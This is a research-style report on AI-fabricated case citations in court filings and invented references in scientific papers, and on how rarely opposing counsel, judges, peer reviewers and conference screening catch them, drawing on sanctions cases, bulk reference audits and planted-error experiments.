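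In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a plaintiff who had tripped on a sidewalk appealed after losing to the City and a landowner. While preparing for oral argument, the appeal judges noticed that her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and misrepresented the law in ten others, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Neither the City's lawyers nor the landowner's had pointed this out, and Judge Hector LaSalle asked the landowner's lawyer why. The City's lawyer later said she had read the brief but focused on the part that concerned the City.

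Both defendants still won the appeal in June 2026. A lawyer who expects to win on the facts may see little point in looking up the other side's cases, particularly when a second defendant might do it. The court later fined the plaintiff's lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500. It also criticised the defendants' lawyers for failing to alert it, but did not sanction them (Flanagan, 2026, *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance*).

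UIC Law Library describes similar failures elsewhere. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that roughly half the cases in one brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers learned about the fabrications only after the court ordered an explanation.

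American lawyers have no general duty to investigate their opponents' filings, though they must report serious misconduct they know about. Some judges now expect more. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, advises lawyers to stop assuming that the cases an opponent cites exist.

Journalists and volunteers usually notice invented citations after a court has acted. Rob Freund, a lawyer who often posts about hallucinated citations, was the first outsider to notice the dispute between Tom Withers and the City of Aberdeen, according to 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*, but the judge already knew about the invented citations by then. Mississippi Today's questions about Judge Wingate's order were an exception to this pattern.

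### Both sides filed fakes

In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer in Louisiana sued a city in Mississippi over legal fees. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found six invented cases in the briefs, four from the City and two from Withers, when it couldn't locate them. All four lawyers involved said they first learned of the problem from the court's order in December 2025.

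Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI and did not verify the results, and a local lawyer who did not check the citations before their signature went on the brief. One local lawyer had let his co-counsel add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read. Opposing lawyers also missed the invented citations. Withers's brief opposing summary judgment responded directly to a City brief that cited an invented case, *Miller v. City of Greenville*, so his lawyers had good reason to look it up.

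The court also missed some errors. After its order, Withers's local lawyer reviewed all his side's filings and reported more misrepresentations, including a fake quotation. He also reported that one of the invented cases appeared in another document. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026 and fined them $8,000 in total. She had already cancelled the trial set for March.

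### Self-represented opponents and unopposed motions

An opponent also needs the means to check citations. Cheong and colleagues interviewed a lawyer who takes public defence work and could not afford Westlaw, relying instead on a free database from the state bar. A person without a lawyer is probably worse off, and may not suspect that an official-looking citation could be fake.

This may distort who appears in the database. A lawyer for a company or public agency can look up an invented case cited by a self-represented opponent, but quite possibly nobody will look up one that a lawyer cites against a self-represented person. Lawyers could therefore be responsible for a larger share of fabrication than their 39% share of American entries suggests.

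If nobody opposes a motion, only the judge and the judge's staff can check it. Nobody knows how often such motions cite invented cases, but a motion that cites them can succeed. In the New York foreclosure case, the court later found more invented cases in a motion that had won relief for the defendant, according to a podcast from the law firm Barclay Damon.

Judges have limited time to check citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Newer language models also put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, which can take longer to verify.

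### Who pays for the checking

Courts have started ordering people who file invented citations to pay the other side. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations, Bloomberg Government reports. A federal judge in Massachusetts ordered a California lawyer to pay opposing counsel up to $10,000 over fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Vaquill's figures combine fee awards with fines. The largest sum it found in an American case involving a lawyer was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, and the median was $3,000.

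These awards largely pay for the time an opponent spends contesting a motion with invented citations, so they reflect the cost of litigation more than the cost of looking up a case. They also depend on who does the work. A Missouri appeal court ordered an appellant to pay $10,000 to the opposing party in *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024). In a later opinion in Charlotin's database, the court did not order a self-represented woman to pay in an unemployment case, partly because the state had not needed to hire outside lawyers to answer her.

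Fee awards give lawyers only a modest reason to check their opponents' citations. A lawyer who looks up forty citations and finds them all genuine can't recover the cost of that time from the other side. If the judge finds the fakes first, as in *Withers*, the fines may go to the court and the filer's opponents may get nothing.

Invented citations also take up the court's time. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases cited in a plaintiff's motion did not exist. He complained that he then had to research lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

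### Certificates and disclosure

Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs and files a paper in an American federal court already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. All four lawyers in *Withers* broke this rule. Judges have still issued more than 100 further orders on AI, ranging from outright bans to mandatory disclosure, according to Cheong and colleagues. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes further proposals in Texas and California.

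| Court | Requirement | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern District of Texas | Cautions lawyers and self-represented people against using AI without checking its output | Issued May 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Florida state courts | Filings must verify that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Adopted May 2026 | UNC Law Library |
| New York state courts | Anyone using AI must independently ensure that a filing contains no fabricated material | Suggested wording for individual judges, 2026 | Flanagan |
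| Texas state courts | Signers must represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed | Demir |
| Fifth Circuit | Certification of AI use across the circuit | Considered and declined | Vaquill |
| Ninth Circuit | Two years of certification, for one sanctioned firm | Imposed June 2026 | Vaquill |

None of these measures seems to assign anyone to check whether the certificates are true. People discover a false certificate the same way they discover a fake citation, by looking up the case.

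Disclosure is weaker still, because knowing that a lawyer used AI doesn't show whether the cases exist. What counts as AI use is also hard to define. One lawyer interviewed by Cheong and colleagues called disclosure orders "vague and unenforceable", since nobody agrees whether generative AI includes something as simple as autocorrect. The local lawyers in *Withers* did not know that their colleagues had used AI, so they could have signed, in good faith, a statement that no AI was used.

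No published study appears to have tested whether these rules reduce fabrication. Individual cases are discouraging. Two months after the Southern District of Texas issued its order, a judge there was dealing with a brief that cited only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied. The lawyer may have filed the brief before the order, however.

Law firms' own rules have failed too. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that the lawyer in *Landberg* admitted breaking his firm's policy of personally verifying AI research. One of the City's lawyers in *Withers* ignored a similar policy at a firm where she was a partner. Withers's lead lawyer apologised to the court in January 2026, then filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case that March. These failures don't show that the rules have no effect, because the record doesn't include cases where a rule led a lawyer to check a brief and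 remove a fake before filing.

Courts have adopted their rules at different times, which would allow a fairer test. A researcher could check random samples of filings from before and after each rule and compare them with samples from courts that had no rule. Counting published rulings would not work, because a new rule may also prompt judges to look harder for invented citations.

Courts could also require lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite, as Judge Wingate's staff now do with his drafts. When the judge in *Withers* demanded copies, both sides admitted that their citations had come from AI and had not been verified. The requirement would not stop everyone. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made hallucinated citations famous in 2023, the lawyers were questioned about their invented cases and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

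## How many fabricated references get past journals and conferences?

Several teams have checked scientific papers in bulk for invented references, but nobody has checked a random sample of court filings for invented cases. Papers are easier to study because many are free to download and databases such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar list most of the academic literature. In the largest study, Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 79% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators, and that about 85% of the non-existent references in a set of biology preprints remain in the published article.

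### How to count references that don't exist

The study covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, dated from 2020 to 2025 and drawn from four collections.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated hallucination rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
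| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain that their method tests only titles, so they set aside references without one (about 18% of the total) and put the rest through three steps.

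1. They searched a database built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for similar titles. They accepted a match if the two titles differed by at most three characters, if one began or ended with the other, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed references to news articles, policy documents and other non-academic material, which left 2.33% unmatched. It also extracted some titles again, because the software had sometimes mistaken a journal's name for the title of the article. A second search brought the unmatched share down to 1.54%.
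3. They looked for the remaining references in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the paper had its own record there, or if at least three other records cited or mentioned the same title. One mention was not enough, because Google Scholar can create an entry for an invented paper from the very article that cites it.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily a fake. It may be in an obscure journal, or have a translated title that no database lists. But these problems existed before ChatGPT, and the unmatched share stayed roughly level until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier level as ordinary error and attribute the rise since then to language models. In their regression, each reference scores 1 if it is unmatched and 0 if it is matched:

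unmatched = constant + ε(month) + venue effect + error

The venue effect accounts for references to some journals always being harder to match. The term ε(month) is the change in the unmatched rate since November 2022, which is used as the estimate of the hallucination rate. If 1% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 1.39% in August 2025, with the same mix of venues, the estimated hallucination rate would be 0.39%. Multiplying this rate by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of fakes.

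This gives a rate for a whole collection without identifying any particular reference as fake, and steady errors in the matching software cancel out. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as a growing habit of citing preprints too new for the databases, would also count as hallucination. Still, the evidence points to language models. Fields with more AI-written text had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing.

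Zhao and colleagues projected the last months of 2025 by fitting a growth curve to the monthly counts, and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for the whole year. They consider this estimate conservative, partly because a real title with invented authors counts as genuine.

### What gets past arXiv's moderators

Zhao and colleagues got their arXiv figure of 78.8% by running the same test on submissions that moderators rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. They then calculated what share of all the estimated fake references, in accepted and rejected manuscripts combined, were in the accepted ones.

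The moderators were not auditing reference lists, so this figure doesn't show how well they would catch fakes if they tried. The 78.8% figure and a hallucination rate 4.5 times as high in rejected manuscripts together imply that those manuscripts held roughly 6% of all submitted references. Rejecting that share at random would have let about 94% of the fakes through. This calculation is rough because the two figures may cover different periods, but it suggests that general screening catches more fakes than chance would and still misses most of them.

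### What survives journal review

The 85.3% figure is closer to a test of peer review. Zhao and colleagues found 9,245 bioRxiv preprints with at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had appeared in journals or conference proceedings, and 2,241 were in the part of PubMed Central that is free to download and reuse. They compared the reference lists of the preprint and published versions, again using the pre-2023 baseline to separate hallucinations from ordinary matching errors. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

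That leaves 14.7% that disappeared, and we don't know why. Reviewers may have spotted some of them, but copy editors could also have queried some. Authors could have cut others while revising, as they sometimes do with genuine references. So the share that reviewers caught in these papers is probably below 14.7%.

The 85.3% escape rate is based only on preprints that were eventually published, so it leaves out any manuscript that was rejected over an invented reference and then abandoned. The other 5,253 preprints had not been published anywhere by December 2025. Some were probably still under review, and others may have been rejected for ordinary reasons. If journals had stopped all of them because of their references, the escape rate would fall to about 37%, assuming each preprint had a similar number of fakes. Nothing suggests that journals did anything like this, but the 85.3% can't be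 read as the share of all submitted fakes that journals miss. It also comes from a different platform than the arXiv figure, so multiplying the two would not give a combined escape rate.

More prestigious journals don't seem to be much better at catching fabricated references. Among biomedical journals, hallucination rates were clearly lower in the top tenth by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but in the rest they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend. The lower rate in the top tenth may reflect more careful authors rather than better checking.

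The number of authors matters more. Papers by one author or a small team had much higher rates than papers by large teams. A larger team may be more likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist, although small teams might also rely more on AI.

### Why the Lancet's count is so much lower

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published a separate audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet*. Among 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). By contrast, Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained about twice that many fabricated references in August 2025 alone.

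The main reason is probably the choice of references to check. The audit covered nearly 2.5 million papers published from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, containing about 125.6 million references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that Topaz's team verified only the references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. For each one, their software retrieved the paper with that number and compared it with the paper named in the reference. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the named paper and classed the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

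An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so this method could catch it only if the reference had acquired a real paper's identifier. The method did not check the other 28.5 million references, which had no identifier, and invented references are probably much more common among them.

The audit also used several filters to remove doubtful cases. Its precision was 91% in a validation test, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 it flagged are genuine. The team did not estimate recall. Zhao and colleagues count the whole statistical excess of unmatched references. This method picks up far more but could include some real ones.

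Zhao and colleagues' method is therefore better for estimating the size of the problem, but the Lancet audit names specific papers, which journals can correct or retract. Both show a steep rise from mid-2024. In the Lancet data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes this as a 12-fold increase in two years.

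Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, but a few had many more. In a 2025 cancer journal article on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references checked were invented. Each invented reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Topaz's team also found signs of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is especially worrying because doctors often rely on reviews to summarise evidence they don't have time to read.

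### Computer science conferences

GPTZero scanned 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers and found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them. Ansari (2026) classified these citations in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, judging 66 entirely invented and 27 a mixture of real and false details. Four combined a working link or arXiv number with the wrong title and authors, so a reader who followed it would find a real paper and might not notice the mismatch.

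Ansari argues that fabricated references get through because each contains several kinds of false detail that make one another look plausible. This may be true of the subtler ones, but he had no information about what the reviewers did. One citation listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. These names look suspicious even without a database search, so many reviewers probably barely looked at the reference lists.

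GPTZero sells the software that found these citations, and it benefits from publicity about what reviewers miss. According to Goldman, the company had reported 50 hallucinated citations a few weeks earlier in papers under review at ICLR, another machine learning conference, and ICLR then hired it to check future submissions. GPTZero's staff confirmed each NeurIPS citation by hand, but no one outside the company seems to have repeated the scan.

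Academic researchers have found similar or higher rates at other conferences. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at the computational linguistics conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software compared cited titles with databases and flagged 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand. They confirmed a hallucinated citation in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 alone had 154, or 3.7% of its papers. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only references that mentioned arXiv or venues connected to ACL.

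Sakai and colleagues also tried to find out whether reviewers filtered out affected papers. Some authors allow ACL's shared reviewing system to publish their submissions, so outsiders can compare these with the accepted papers. The software flagged 30.3% of the public submissions from the February 2025 round, which fed into ACL 2025, and 17.7% of the papers that appeared at the conference. Sakai and colleagues conclude that peer review filters out such papers to some extent.

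This comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody checked the flagged submissions by hand, and among the accepted papers only about one flagged paper in ten contained a hallucinated citation. If the same proportion held for submissions, about 3% of all submissions contained one, and rejecting all of those would have lowered the flagged share only from 30% to about 28%. Something else must explain most of the drop. Authors may have tidied their references before publication, or reviewers may have rejected papers with messy bibliographies for other reasons. Also, only about 16% of submissions in that round were public, and authors who make their submissions public may well be more careful than others.

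In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked references in computing education, a smaller field. They narrowed 113,588 references published since 2021 to 464 suspicious ones and searched for each by hand. Only 30 were hallucinated, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

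Of the 30, 17 had a real title with at least some invented authors. Zhao and colleagues' method would have accepted all 17. They cite earlier work suggesting that such cases are fairly rare, so computing education may be unusual. But Denny and colleagues looked for mismatched authors, and their result suggests that a title check could miss a large share of fabricated references.

| Study | Papers checked | Share affected | Which references it could catch |
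|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit, reported by CIDRAP | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.4% | Those with a PubMed identifier |
| Ansari, using GPTZero's data | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | Those that GPTZero flagged and its staff confirmed |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | 2.3% | Those with mismatched authors, or missing titles from computing education venues |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | 3.7% | Those mentioning arXiv or ACL venues |

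The differences between these shares may come more from the studies' methods than from their fields. None of them is the fraction of fabricated references that got past review, because none of the studies counted the ones reviewers stopped.

A reviewer who looks up a reference can still wrongly conclude that it exists. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for an invented paper on attacks against language models, which at least two papers had cited. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries, which other papers cite but which lead to no real publication, have increased steeply since 2024. A researcher credited with an invented paper can be better placed to notice it. Nature (2026) describes how a researcher named Cabanac became suspicious of a citation that resembled one of his own preprints. The citation gave the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published the work, and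 its identifier did not lead to the preprint.

### ACL checks its accepted papers

ACL 2026 is the clearest case of a conference checking references itself. The program chairs write in their message in ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) that they used a tool called WisPaper to flag suspicious citations in the final versions of accepted papers. They and the senior area chairs, who oversee the reviewing in each subject, then confirmed by hand that the references did not exist. They found more than 100 papers this way and rejected them.

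The chairs do not say exactly how many papers they screened. The conference accepted 4,459 papers, 2,296 for its main program and 2,163 for Findings, a companion publication. If that total excludes the papers the chairs removed, they screened slightly over 4,550. Either way, at least 2.2% of the papers that had passed review contained an invented reference. The true share could be higher, since nobody has reported how many fake references WisPaper missed.

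The chairs waited to run the check until papers had been accepted and no longer had to be anonymous. By then, reviewers had spent time on papers that the conference went on to reject, and some authors may already have booked travel. The chairs recommend that future conferences check references both at submission and before publication. The later check is still useful because authors can add references after review.

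Sakai and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same conference's proceedings, had argued against punishing authors in this way because an author can copy a bad entry from Google Scholar without using AI, and a few wrong references can be corrected. The chairs held that authors must verify every source themselves, whatever tool supplied it. ACL later required the rejected papers to go through normal resubmission, so their authors could not just fix the references and have the papers reinstated.

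### Checks at submission

EMNLP now checks references before peer review. GPTZero announced that its detector would check every reference in every paper submitted to EMNLP 2026, and that senior members of the program committee would examine whatever it flags. A paper with even one unverifiable reference may be rejected without review, and its authors may be barred from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

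Human checking matters a great deal when penalties are this severe. Denny and colleagues cleared more than nine in ten of the suspicious references they checked. Even where the software had matched a title, the mistake was often in the publisher's database rather than the paper. A hurried committee member could easily mistake an obscure but real source for a fake.

Other organisations have focused on penalties. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for people who submit fabricated references, that the computing society ACM may retract papers over them, and that one journal bars authors from resubmitting the work. Penalties give authors a reason to check their references, but publishers still need a way to detect fabricated ones.

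The clearest examples of routine screening come from computer science. For medicine, Topaz's team recommended that publishers verify references automatically before peer review, and noted that studies have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. According to an accompanying commentary in *The Lancet*, authors must take responsibility for the whole manuscript, including the references.

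### Do AI-use policies change what authors do?

Most leading journals now have rules on AI, but these mainly require authors to disclose that they used it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, checked 5,114 journals for AI policies in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, 2 allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. They also estimated the amount of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers published between 2021 and mid-2025, and found that it grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

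Very few authors disclosed using AI. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, about 0.1%, acknowledged AI help with the writing. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but even then about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one whose authors disclosed it. About 70% of journals had an AI policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers came from those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference.

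These findings don't prove that the policies failed. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its rules, so they couldn't compare papers from before and after. Some policies may have been too new to affect papers that had spent months in review. The software also can't distinguish using AI to write an argument from using it to correct grammar, and many journals allow both. If a policy is meant to get authors to disclose AI use, growth in AI-written text is weak evidence of whether it worked. The low disclosure rate is stronger evidence against the policies.

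Fear of how others will react may explain some of the silence, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Unclear rules may also contribute. Bradford quotes a critic, Glynn, who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends.

The machine learning conference ICML has shown that a conference can enforce rules on AI. In 2026 it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models in reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Because those rules apply only to reviews, the case doesn't show whether enforcement would reduce invented references in papers.

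He and Bu did not measure invented references either. EMNLP offers a better test, because it published its 2025 papers before it began screening every bibliography. Researchers could apply Sakai and colleagues' method to the 2026 papers to see whether the affected share had fallen from 3.7%. They would also need to compare EMNLP with a similar conference that did not screen, since authors may be getting more careful everywhere and newer AI models may invent fewer references.

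## How many planted errors do expert reviewers find?

Tests with planted errors give a true detection rate, which studies of published papers rarely can. In the best-known tests, reviewers at medical journals found between a quarter and a third of the serious planted errors.

The researcher sends the altered document out for ordinary review and compares the reviewers' reports with the list of planted errors. Deciding whether a reviewer found an error takes some judgement, since a reviewer may criticize the statistics in general without naming the planted mistake. A complete test would also count the correct passages that reviewers question. The main results of the journal experiments cover only the errors found, so they don't include a false alarm rate.

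### Three experiments at medical journals

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had accepted but not yet published, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number. One group received the paper in the usual way, without knowing about the study, and the groups' scores did not differ significantly.

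For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about an invented trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The 203 reviewers who returned reports to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Baxt and colleagues scored reviewers on the errors they found, not on whether they suspected that the trial was invented.

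The largest of the three experiments, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 607 BMJ reviewers and used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 of the reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments.

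| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | About 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major in each paper | 2.58 to 3.0 | 29% to 33% |

Schroter and colleagues also tested training, giving some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a self-taught package, but the effects were small. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers 10 trials of reviewer training, but its result on error detection comes from only one. In that trial, untrained reviewers identified 2.7 of nine errors and trained reviewers identified 3.25, still missing almost two thirds. According to a summary of the BMJ's training trial on a site run by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent six months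 later.

These counts may understate how many errors reviewers can find. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote that she had unknowingly reviewed one of the BMJ's test papers, which had eight planted errors. She listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more. Nobody took up the offer, so her score would have been three at most, even if she had noticed more.

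Stopping early can't explain all the misses, though. In both the Baxt and Schroter experiments, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. A reviewer willing to see a paper published has no reason to leave a fatal flaw out of the review, so most of these reviewers probably didn't notice the flaws they failed to report.

All three experiments took place before AI writing tools existed, and they tested flaws in method more than invented sources. A reviewer can spot biased randomisation by reading the paper carefully, but usually has to search a database to discover that a reference is fake. Looking up a reference takes less expertise than judging a method, so reviewers who are told to do it might find far more than a third of the fakes. Reviewers who aren't told to will probably do worse, since an estimated 85% of hallucinated references in biology preprints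 survived into the published versions.

Newer figures for human reviewers seem scarce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) still relies on controlled trials in which reviewers found a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Researchers now run similar tests on AI systems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found that the best single system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

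### Doctors checking AI advice

In the closest recent experiments with AI-written text, which come from medicine, researchers planted wrong information instead of invented references. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual mistake or a potentially harmful omission.

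The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately fix the errors. If that range describes each of the four errors separately, 25% to 35% of the doctors adequately corrected each one, which is close to the journal results. The similarity may be a coincidence because the tasks are so different. The study had no comparison group checking drafts written by human colleagues, so it can't show whether AI authorship made the doctors less careful.

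*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did have a comparison group. The trial gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, and they could consult ChatGPT's diagnosis for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six diagnoses. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

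All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Because every participant took the course, the trial couldn't measure its effect. It may have helped, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from the AI's errors.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for if it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before they report a find.

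Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same mammograms as a separate set, half of which showed cancer.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), however, Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that many of the misses were hasty button presses by people who had seen the target. Wolfe's group later found that people searching harder, luggage-like pictures kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

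The effect probably applies to a reviewer who skims a reference list. An estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were hallucinated in August 2025, making them rarer than the tools in Wolfe's hardest condition. Sakai and colleagues note that most affected conference papers contain only a few invented citations among real ones, and that perhaps only readers who know the cited work well would notice them. Rarity should have much less effect on someone who looks up every reference, because a database returns the same result whatever the checker expects.

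The share of fakes also matters in the design of seeded tests. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 researchers judged 104 images, half of which AI had altered to change the apparent result of an experiment. Journal reviewers see a much smaller share of fakes, so a detection rate from such a balanced set is likely to be too optimistic.

### When somebody seems to have checked already

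People also look less carefully at work that they think has already passed a check. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half saw boards that a robot had apparently inspected first. The two groups spent about the same time and looked over about as much of each board. But late in the session, the people following the robot found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same defects. The people following the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they were looking at.

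This result is worrying for courts and journals because hours spent on review, or a signature confirming it, may be poor evidence of how closely anyone read the work. The lawyer in the California dog case similarly relied on human checkers, assuming that someone had already vetted the citations in the record.

People using AI systems often stop thinking questions through for themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and, in most conditions, an AI assistant that was secretly set to be right or wrong. People were 25 percentage points more accurate than those working without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

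Some of this may be specific to AI. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (2026) describes a study in which people sorted images using advice that was right only half the time. When the researchers said the advice came from AI, people with a positive attitude to AI did worse than more sceptical people, but attitudes to AI made no difference when the researchers said the advice came from humans.

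There is contrary evidence too. In *['ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail]*, a trial with 186 Turkish medical students,

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) showed each student a diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, that contradicted the student's own. The students changed only about 15% of their diagnoses in response and gave the advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in similar experiments. But the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial measured the students' willingness to follow AI, not their ability to catch its errors.

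### Do warnings help?

In the same trial, half of the students saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no warning. The students were already sceptical, so the warning could do little to make them more so.

A more specific warning worked better in a Boston University study described in Scientific American. The researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then gave them both kinds of task. The warned students were significantly more likely to verify the summaries, but not the maths. Some said they had trusted AI's ability at maths from the start, and some blamed the time limit.

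Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects across the research they reviewed, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. But they note that most studies record whether people relied on the AI, and few measure whether anyone checked it.

This suggests that courts and journals should tell reviewers that AI drafts often contain invented cases or references, and ask them to look up the citations, instead of just cautioning them about AI in general. None of these experiments tested that instruction. A researcher could test it fairly cheaply by giving law clerks AI-drafted briefs with a known number of invented cases and warning only half of the clerks.

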